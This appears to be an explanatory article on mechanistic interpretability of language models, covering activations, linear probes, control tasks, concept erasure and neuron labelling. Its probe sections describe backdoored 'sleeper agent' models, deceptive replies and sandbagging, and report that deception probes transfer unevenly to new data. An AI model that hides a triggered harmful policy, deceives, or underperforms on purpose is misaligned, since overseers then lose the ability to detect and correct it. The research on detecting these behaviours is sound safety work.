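# Why large language models resist interpretation: what internal activations show, and why small structural changes are hard to explain

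## What can be recorded from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does this in layers, using multiplication, addition and a few simple nonlinear functions. Training sets numbers called weights, which then stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ from text to text. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation exactly, as often as they like.

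Interpretability researchers use such numbers to try to explain what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Those in the mechanistic branch study which internal steps produce a behaviour and how changing those steps affects it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this branch at length.

### From a token to a prediction

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a capable model continues with "8", even though the prompt does not contain the word "spider".

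Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks of characters that may be whole words or fragments. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). A table of weights, called the embedding, then turns each token's number into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights that Meta released for download, each vector has 4,096 entries.

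From here on the vector goes by the name of residual stream. Each token has its own, and it runs through the whole network. The network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and each of its layers has two blocks: attention, then a feed-forward block. Each block computes an update from the stream and adds it back in:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ stands for the streams of all the tokens after i updates, and Fᵢ is the next block. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and therefore 64 updates. Because every step is an addition, the state at the end is the embedding plus everything that the blocks added, a way of writing it that Barez and colleagues call central to mechanistic work:

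h₆₄ = h₀ + F₀(h₀) + F₁(h₁) + … + F₆₃(h₆₃)

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the 8B model has 32 attention heads in each layer. Follow one of them at the last token of the prompt, "is". The head multiplies the stream at "is" by a weight matrix to get a query. It multiplies the stream at every token so far, "is" included, by two further matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's width (128 here), gives that token a score. Softmax, a function that exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into attention weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to those weights and passes the sum through a fourth matrix into the stream at "is". If "webs" gets a weight of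 0.7, most of what this head adds at "is" comes from the stream at "webs". (Two refinements in Llama 3: groups of four heads share their keys and values, which saves memory, and a rotation of queries and keys makes the scores depend on how far apart two tokens stand.)

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, 14,336 of them per layer in this model. The textbook neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple curve: a = σ(w · x + b). Llama's neurons are a little more elaborate. The module listing in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) has three weight matrices per block ("gate", "up" and "down") and a curve called SiLU, so that the activation of neuron j is

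aⱼ = SiLU(gⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vectors gⱼ and uⱼ have 4,096 weights each, and x is a rescaled copy of the stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate on the second. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive. The neuron adds aⱼdⱼ to the stream, where dⱼ is its column in the "down" matrix and has another 4,096 weights. Each neuron therefore has 12,288 weights and one activation per token.

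The rescaling of the stream before each block is a normalization, a step that divides a set of numbers by some measure of their overall size. Softmax is one example, and Llama's blocks use another, RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a trained weight. If all the entries of the stream doubled, x would hardly change. So how much an update affects later blocks depends on how large everything else in the stream is. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations, reasoning that for a fixed input it amounts to one scaling factor, plus terms that fold into the neighbouring weights. That is fair for describing a single run, but an experiment that alters the stream generally alters the factor too.

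After the last update, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has a row for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the normalized stream is that token's score, or logit, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

### How many numbers, and who can see them

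With these dimensions the count is simple multiplication. For each token that Llama-3.1-8B processes, a researcher can save:

| Quantity | Arithmetic | Values per token |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 32 layers × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Residual stream, at the start and after each layer | 33 × 4,096 | 135,168 |
| Attention weights | 32 layers × 32 heads | 1,024 for each token attended to |
| Output scores | one per vocabulary entry | about 128,000 |

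Researchers can also record queries, keys, values, and the two factors multiplied to produce each neuron's value. A text of a thousand tokens gives about 459 million neuron activations, which take up less than a gigabyte at two bytes each. The largest Llama 3 model, with 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, has about 6.7 million neuron values per token. An ordinary research budget can cover the storage for all of this.

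Researchers use the word "neuron" both for entries of the residual stream and for units in the feed-forward block. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B as having 33 layers with 4,096 neurons each, which counts the residual stream entries and leaves out the 14,336 feed-forward units per layer. The distinction matters because the activation function in the feed-forward block acts on each neuron separately, so each one can arguably be treated as a unit of the computation. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation singles out individual entries of the residual stream in this way, so a meaningful quantity is as likely to lie along a direction that combines several entries as along a single entry.

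Making such recordings requires access to the model's weights. The public page for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* gives commands for running the model on one's own machine, and anyone who does so can add code that saves each vector as the network computes it. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through an interface its developer controls. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful models at the time of writing were closed-weight, with users sending in text and getting text back, sometimes with probabilities attached.

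*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access to a model into black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internals, such as log-probabilities or hidden activations) and white-box (all activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further). The definition of grey-box access varies. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* it covers little more than output probabilities, which would rule out recording almost everything in the table above. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

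Findings about the internals of the leading closed models mostly come from the companies that built them, and outsiders can repeat the method only on other models. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studied the spider prompt in Claude, Anthropic's closed model. *J-Space* (2026), a community article, then tried a similar prompt on Google's open-weight Gemma, and Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* runs the spider prompt on an open-weight Qwen model whose internals visitors can browse. These are useful checks on the method, but they don't verify the findings about Claude.

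### Why a complete record does not explain the answer

Researchers can record far more from a language model than neuroscientists can from a brain. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares having a model's weights and activations to having a perfect map of a person's brain and a separate electrode on every neuron. Researchers can also run the same prompt a thousand times, set one activation to any value, and see how the result changes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) likens their position to that of a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of the body, but says understanding remains elusive.

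The recorded values have no labels for what they represent. Suppose neuron 9,017 in layer 20 has the value 1.3 at the token "webs". A researcher can use the weights to work out exactly how the network produced 1.3 and exactly what vector the neuron then added to the stream, but the weights don't show whether the neuron has to do with animals, weaving, the end of a clause, or all three. Keller and Eisenmann make the same distinction between the hardware and the sequence of matrix multiplications, which are well understood, and the purpose of individual parameters, which is not.

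Language models also have no design document. An engineer studying an unfamiliar program can hope to find its source code or the person who wrote it, but what people wrote for a language model was the training procedure. It starts from random weights and adjusts them, over an enormous number of attempts at predicting the next word, to make the correct word a little more likely. Nobody decided that layer 20 should handle animals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that networks are grown rather than built. The missing labels therefore never existed, and researchers have to work them out by experiment.

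Then there is the matter of how many parts contribute to one answer. Since the final stream is a sum, the score of any output token k is a sum too:

zₖ = (1/r) × (wₖ · embedding + Σ wₖ · heads + Σ wₖ · neurons)

where wₖ is the unembedding row for that token (with the trained weights of the last normalization folded in) and r is the size by which the normalization divides. In Llama-3.1-8B the bracket has 459,777 terms: one embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 458,752 neuron outputs. The margin by which "8" beats "6" is the net result of all of them, some pushing one way and some the other. One could sort the terms and look at the largest. But that list shows only direct contributions. A neuron in layer 5 also changes what the blocks in the 27 layers above it compute, and its indirect effect may be far greater than its own term in the sum.

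A full record explains the answer in one sense, because it leaves nothing out and anyone can follow the arithmetic from the first token to the last. But following it takes no less work than running the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. On their account, an explanation picks out regularities, so that a short description reproduces the observations and predicts new ones. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no more enlightening. A trace of the spider prompt doesn't by itself let anyone predict how the model will answer a question about crabs.

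Researchers therefore look for larger or better-chosen units than single numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is about a spider". Many researchers take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations and measure its strength by how far the stream extends along that direction. A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. This is geometrically possible because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for vastly more than 4,096 directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular, rather than exactly so. Whether large language models work this way is still an open question. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

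All of this assumes that a model contains something humans can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this is a conjecture. Their version, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, holds that humans can understand the algorithms that let a network generalize. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which people have no word. Both views may be right about different parts of the same model.

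### Recorded, decodable, used, explained

Some claims about a model's internals are much stronger than others, and much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one. The spider prompt can illustrate four such claims.

The weakest claim about a model's activations is that someone has recorded a value. For example, running a prompt containing the token "webs" through Llama-3.1-8B and saving the residual stream at that token after layer 16 gives 4,096 numbers. The numbers are indisputable, but no conclusion about spiders follows from them.

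A stronger claim is that a property is decodable from the recording, meaning that some function of the 4,096 numbers can distinguish, for example, prompts about spiders from prompts about other animals. The function is often a probe, a small classifier trained on activations for that purpose. If it succeeds, the information is present in some form, but the model may not have inferred that the prompt is about a spider. The prompt contains the word "webs", and a probe that had only learned to detect that word would still give the right answer. Prompts that hint at spiders in different words would be a fairer test, but even a probe that passed it would not show whether the rest of the network uses the information.

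The claim that the model uses the property is causal, so supporting it requires an intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting the philosopher Harding, set three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, which is decodability. Removing that information must make the model worse at the task. Finally, it must be possible to cause the corresponding mistake by planting false information. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because many kinds of damage to a network will spoil an answer, but only fairly specific damage will produce a particular wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues report such a result. When they replaced the direction for "spider" inside Claude with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

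Even so, the swap does not explain the mechanism, because it does not show which heads carried information from "spins webs" to later tokens, which neurons turned that information into "spider", or how "spider" and "legs" together produced an eight. Barez and colleagues argue in general that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism precisely. A mechanistic explanation would name every step between prompt and answer and predict what happens when someone alters any one of them. Matching the model's outputs is not enough, since two networks can produce identical answers in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask that the intermediate stages of the explanation match the model's own intermediate activations, layer by layer.

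How close the match has to be is partly a choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one only ever interprets a network at a given scale of precision, so someone who wants to influence a model's behaviour can use a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee it. An account of the spider prompt that got the two main steps right but ignored thousands of small contributions might be good enough for influencing the model's behaviour but inadequate for guaranteeing it.

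## Predicting properties from activations with probes

Probes are the standard tool for testing whether a property can be decoded from a model's activations. In the late 2010s, most probing studies focused on grammar, for example by testing whether a word's part of speech could be predicted from a layer's activations. Researchers have since used probes to test for properties such as whether a statement is true or a reply is deceptive. The technique has changed little, and most of the debate has been about what a high score means.

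### How a probing study works

To test whether Llama-3.1-8B distinguishes true statements from false ones, a researcher starts with labelled inputs, say 5,000 sentences like "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru", half of them true. She runs each sentence through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at the last token after every layer. The last token is a common choice because attention can bring information there from the whole sentence. Some researchers average over all the tokens instead, or feed the probe the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary.

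She sets 1,000 sentences aside and trains a classifier on the other 4,000, one layer at a time. A linear probe computes

p(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the saved activation vector. Training adjusts the 4,096 weights in w and the constant b until p is high for true sentences and low for false ones. In geometric terms, the probe looks for a flat boundary with the true sentences on one side. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), puts one or more layers of neurons between h and the answer, so that the boundary can bend.

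Only the probe's accuracy on the sentences she set aside is informative, because the activations have so many dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any 4,097 points in general position, whatever their labels. Her probe could therefore score 100% on its 4,000 training sentences even if she had labelled them by tossing a coin.

Plotting that accuracy against depth gives a layer-by-layer curve. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has an embedding layer and two layers above it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports part-of-speech accuracies for ELMo of 93.7% at the embedding, 97.5% at the first layer and 97.3% at the second. The rise makes sense because "love" can be a noun or a verb, and its embedding is the same in either case. The small drop afterwards is less trustworthy, because with another random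 seed the two upper layers scored 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses their order.

There is an even simpler way to get a direction, which needs no fitting at all. Average the activations of the true sentences, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

d = μ_true − μ_false

The score of a new sentence is d · h, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues used this difference-of-means direction in 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then follows a harmful policy. They built the direction from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". It identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.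 AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

### A probe that finds the wrong direction

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The first represents topic (2 for cities, 0 for chemical elements) and the second represents truth (1 for true, 0 for false). All the true statements in the training set happen to be about cities, and all the false ones about elements. The true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones (0, 0), so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 1). The point halfway between the averages is (1, 0.5), and its dot product with the direction gives the threshold, 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5.

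| Statement | Activation | Score | Verdict at threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (2,1) | 5 | true |
| False, about an element | (0,0) | 0 | false |
| False, about a city | (2,0) | 4 | true (wrong) |
| True, about an element | (0,1) | 1 | false (wrong) |

The probe classifies every held-out statement correctly if it comes from the same two groups as the training set, but gets every statement from the other two groups wrong. The model does represent truth, on a separate axis, but the probe's direction mostly follows topic because the training groups differ more in topic than in truth.

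If the researcher had collected true and false statements on both topics, the averages would have been (1,1) and (1,0). The direction would then have been (0,1) and the threshold 0.5, and the probe would have classified all four kinds of statement correctly. Nobody would make so crude a mistake with real data, but a researcher can only balance the properties she has thought of, and true and false sentences may also differ in length, tone or how common their words are.

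### Control tasks and description length

Even with well-balanced data, the probe may be accurate because it has learned the task from its thousands of labelled training examples. If it has enough capacity, it can do this while using the activations for little more than identifying each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag from the 45 in their data, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred, so that "dog" might be a preposition throughout. ELMo cannot have learned this tagging from text, so a probe that reproduces it has presumably memorised it word by word. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on this control task its selectivity. On ELMo's first layer they found:

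| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real grammar and 21.6 points on the nonsense task. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would raise accuracy without revealing much about grammar.

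Control tasks have their own problems. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that random tagging makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the control leaves out the ambiguity that makes real tagging hard and is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a model through prompts rather than with a separate classifier. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper pointed the opposite way. Random tags depend only on the word's identity, which activations do carry, so it is wrong to assume that activations contain nothing relevant to the control task. Selectivity is therefore a good warning sign, but it does not cleanly separate what the probe learned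 from what the model encodes.

Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at p = 0.5, about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the code has to pay for that too. In the online version, Alice sends a small first block of labels without help, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to send the next block, they retrain on everything so far, and so on. The total length is

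L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations)

where K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is how many labels Bob has after block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those. If a few examples reveal the pattern, the code is short. If the probe has to memorise words one at a time, it keeps assigning low probabilities to labels in the next block and the code gets long.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random tags |
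|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 kilobits |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but code length is shorter for real tags. A second code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave a similar gap at the first layer (85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random tags). Training with this code can also prune neurons the probe doesn't need. At the first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags.

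They also showed that accuracy alone can mislead, by replacing all of ELMo's weights above the embedding with random ones and probing again. Probes identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy from the trained first layer and 95.7% from the random one, which is still well above the 91.3% from the embedding alone. Random layers mix in information about neighbouring words, which a probe can use. The gap in code length was wider, with 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one.

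Researchers now adapt such controls to the shortcuts that probes might use in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning recover the correct answer when patched (copied) into another run. Early states recover it more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more information than position.

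### When a linear probe fails, and why it so often succeeds

Low probe accuracy can also mislead, because a linear probe can miss information that the activations contain. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, so its hidden states must have contained the information needed for the answer. A linear probe on those hidden states reached only about 20%.

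An MLP probe may decode a property that a linear probe misses, but it brings back the problem of memorisation. A 2025 proof shows that a flexible enough mapping can match even an untrained network to an algorithm the researcher chooses. No level of probe flexibility is neutral. Most researchers start with a linear probe, and if it fails, the safest conclusion is that this probe, with this much data, could not decode the property at this layer and token.

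The division experiment was part of an attempt to explain the opposite puzzle, namely why linear probes work so well on networks that are anything but linear. The explanation starts from the parts of a transformer that read the residual stream by plain matrix multiplication: the value and output matrices of attention heads, and the unembedding. Suppose one of them reads a feature in context c by computing w · h(c). Split h(c) into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds nothing to the dot product. Two contexts that require the same reading must therefore have the same component along w, however much they differ otherwise. With several such readings the direction becomes a subspace, fixed by the weights and shared by every context. In the simplest case,

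h(c) = α(c) d + η(c)

where d is the feature's direction, α(c) is its strength in this context, and η(c) is everything else, perpendicular to d. A linear probe has the same form as the model's own linear readers, so it can find d too.

Saurez and colleagues also predict that the word for a concept should itself give the concept's direction. For example, the activation for "France" should point the same way as the one for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They tested this in Llama-3-8B by comparing class words with indirect descriptions in each head. A class word was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 91.5% of heads for countries, 97.6% for animals, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters.

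That fits both the theory and an older explanation by Jiang and colleagues (2024), who attribute linear structure to next-token prediction and the kinds of solutions gradient descent tends to find. The division network offers some evidence for choosing between them. With the MLP output, only some random seeds produced the circular arrangement of numbers that a linear probe can read, which suggests that gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee it. However, this is one small network on one task.

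The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its definitions. It covers features that a linear reader can decode and concludes that they occupy a fixed linear subspace. This reasonably explains why properties close to the model's output are easy to probe. It explains less about features that only the feed-forward neurons use. Those neurons can compute "exactly one of A and B" from a direction for A and a direction for B, even though no flat boundary in the incoming stream separates the cases where this is true from those where it is false. The theorem also doesn't establish the converse, so a probe may decode a property that the model doesn't use.

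### Information the model may not use

To test whether a model uses a property, one can remove it and see what gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) does this with the probe's own direction w, by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

The probe now gives the same answer for every input, since h̃ · w = 0. Researchers then run the rest of the model on h̃ instead of h and compare its performance with that of an ordinary run. A new probe can often still predict the property using another direction, so researchers repeat the training and projection, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection.

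The example with cities and elements shows how erasure can go wrong. Projecting out the bad direction (2,1) moves true statements about cities from (2,1) to (0,0), the same point as false statements about elements. False statements about cities end up at (0.4, −0.8) and true ones about elements at (−0.4, 0.8). This unintentionally destroys most of the information about topic. Some information about truth survives, because the second coordinate still averages 0.4 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If the model then did worse at judging statements, we couldn't tell whether losing information about truth or about topic was responsible. Projecting out (0,1) would have removed truth and left topic alone.

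*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses two other erasers. Mean projection removes only the direction between the two groups' average activations. For a yes-or-no property, this is enough to defeat linear probes, because once the two groups have the same average, no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the activations. LEACE also defeats linear probes, and it makes the smallest change to the activations that can do so. After either method, nonlinear predictors may still recover the property, and so may the transformer's own feed-forward blocks, which are nonlinear.

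A drop in performance after a clean erasure is evidence that the model used the information. Barez and colleagues point out that the absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another route. Researchers can also patch the probed component from one input into another and check whether the output changes to match.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, applied this kind of scrutiny on a large scale. They tested GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, each with about six to eight billion weights, on adding and multiplying numbers below 100. Arithmetic is a good test for misattributed probe results because the quantities depend on one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may be detecting that partial product instead. The concept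 was decodable at the equals sign in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. The criterion was lenient, since the average activation only had to vary with the concept's value by more than chance.

They then examined the shapes the activations formed, mostly helix-like curves, and projected out a list of related concepts. They counted a shape as belonging to the concept only if the evidence for it grew after this removal. In 1,330 tests, which include repeats under different preprocessing, 19% of shapes met that standard. Only 46 passed every test, including one in which removing the shape's directions had to affect the output. That count is low partly because the thresholds were strict and because the last digit of a product, as a function of the partial product, more or less automatically fails the test of belonging. It seems more informative to me that removal affected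 the output for 41% of the shapes that belonged to their concept and 42% of those that didn't. The probes did generally find relevant information, since ablating everything a probe had found lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average, though by only 5.0 in Llama.

Probes can also decode information after the model has stopped using it. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate nested true-or-false expressions, writing out each intermediate result. They trained probes and also measured capacity, α = 2/N*, where N* is the number of random dimensions needed to separate the "true" cases from the "false" ones with a flat boundary. Capacity is therefore higher when fewer dimensions are needed. For any given result, capacity peaked just before the model wrote it down, fell, and rose again less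 sharply when the model needed it for the next step. Probe accuracy stayed high long after the first peak, because a probe can use all the dimensions at once and so can still decode a result that the model isn't currently using. Capacity only describes geometry and can't prove that the model uses a result, but it can show changes that probe accuracy misses.

### Truth and deception probes on new data

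Several groups have reported that language models represent truth along a direction in their activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, credit Marks and Tegmark (2024) with finding this linear structure for true and false statements across datasets. Yoo and Skapars study the related problem of detecting deceptive replies, particularly whether a probe still works on a kind of deception missing from its training data.

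They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model tuned for conversation, and averaged the residual stream at layer 15 over each reply. They trained a logistic-regression probe on replies from role-playing scenarios that GPT-4o had labelled honest or deceptive, leaving out the ambiguous ones. They then tested the probe on three other datasets. Two involve insider trading, one built around a report on the trade and the other around a request to confirm what happened. The third involves sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

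The probe trained on the role-playing data reached an AUROC of 0.874 on the confirmation data, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The researchers then took the 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most, and trained new probes within them on labels from each test set. These scored 0.869 on held-out sandbagging data and at least 0.936 on the other two. So the role-playing components contained the information needed for all three test sets, but the original probe used a direction that worked for role-playing and not much else, as in the example with cities and elements.

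They next searched for components on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer. Starting from none, they kept adding whichever component most improved the score on labelled examples from the target dataset. With 8 to 15 components on average, AUROC rose by 0.22 on the reports and 0.23 on sandbagging. These gains are only an upper bound, and the search isn't a usable method, because it requires labels from the dataset to which the probe is supposed to generalize. Simpler selection rules did worse. Probes using the components with the most variance scored much lower on the two hard datasets, and probes using the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the original.

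A method that needs no target labels recovered part of the gain. For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples, described the contrast, and rated how well it would probably generalize. A probe using the 19 components with the best ratings in two runs scored 0.881 on the reports, closing 78% of the gap to the upper bound. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. These results come from one model, one layer and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not ablate the chosen components to test whether the model uses them.

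Despite such failures, developers are already running probes on deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár and colleagues, 2026) thanks a team at Google for adding probes to production versions of Gemini, the company's main family of language models. Yoo and Skapars cite the same paper for the finding that probes with strong results on familiar data can generalize unevenly to new data. Probes are appealing because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,096 extra multiplications for each vector it reads, compared with the billions the model performs per token.

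### Detecting a property and explaining a behaviour

The gap between decoding a property and showing that the model uses it matters more for some purposes than others. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for establishing that information is present, comparing layers, auditing a model for sensitive information, triage, and suggesting hypotheses to test by intervention. In their view, probe results don't justify claiming that a model uses or lacks a property, and a probe alone isn't a mechanistic explanation.

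They also list evaluating a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing, yet they defend the sleeper-agent detector as a good one. I think the two positions are compatible. A detector doesn't have to measure the signal that causes the bad behaviour, as long as what it measures reliably accompanies that behaviour. Declaring a model safe because the detector finds nothing requires the same correlation to hold in situations nobody has tested. On sandbagging, the role-playing probe did only slightly better than chance.

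## Interpreting neurons and learned features

Researchers use a probe to look for a property they already have in mind. They can also start with a part of the network and work out what it responds to. Neurons were the natural parts to start with, but by 2023 many researchers had decided that neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of units from the model's activations. In late 2026 several groups went back to neurons, and researchers now disagree about whether leaving them was a mistake.

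### Reading a neuron by its strongest examples

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to run a large collection of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where the activation was highest. If the top twenty passages are all about Colorado, the researcher labels it a Colorado neuron.

The top twenty passages out of a billion tokens are a very small and unusual sample. If the neuron's activation reaches 9 on mentions of Colorado but only 6 on mentions of tornadoes, the top twenty will contain no tornadoes, even if the text is full of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a similar real neuron, with a main role related to Colorado and a rare tornado mode.

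The text used to study a neuron also affects what the neuron appears to represent. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences from several text collections by how strongly they activated one neuron in BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences in each collection shared an obvious theme, but the theme differed between collections. Any collection covers only some subjects, and the sentences furthest along almost any direction in activation space tend to resemble one another. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence about the neuron unless the same theme also appears in a different kind of text.

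Looking only at a neuron's highest activations also misses the strongly negative ones in gated models like Llama. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) examined twelve models trained by others. In the gated models, nearly half the components that carried a prediction did so with negative activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2,760 pushes the model towards "John" when the prompt is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activations are negative in both cases, so it adds its output vector in reverse. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Anyone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated subjects, although the neuron's contribution is the same in both.

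### Scoring a guess by its predictions

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI devised a way to test guesses about what a neuron responds to. They showed GPT-4 passages marked with one neuron's activations and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on a set of passages from the explanation alone. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the explanation doesn't help.

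For example, a neuron might be labeled "mentions of Colorado" and have real activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 on a four-token passage. Predicted activations of 0, 0, 10, 0 score 1, since correlation ignores scale. Now suppose the test adds a second passage, about a tornado, with real activations of 0, 6, 0, 0. The predicted activations for this passage are all 0, and the score over all eight tokens falls to 0.77. A label that scores perfectly on the top examples scores lower once the test includes text where the neuron activates on something else.

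They ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls that about 1.7% of them, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the most generous measure they used. In 2023, a team at Anthropic had a human rater grade neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

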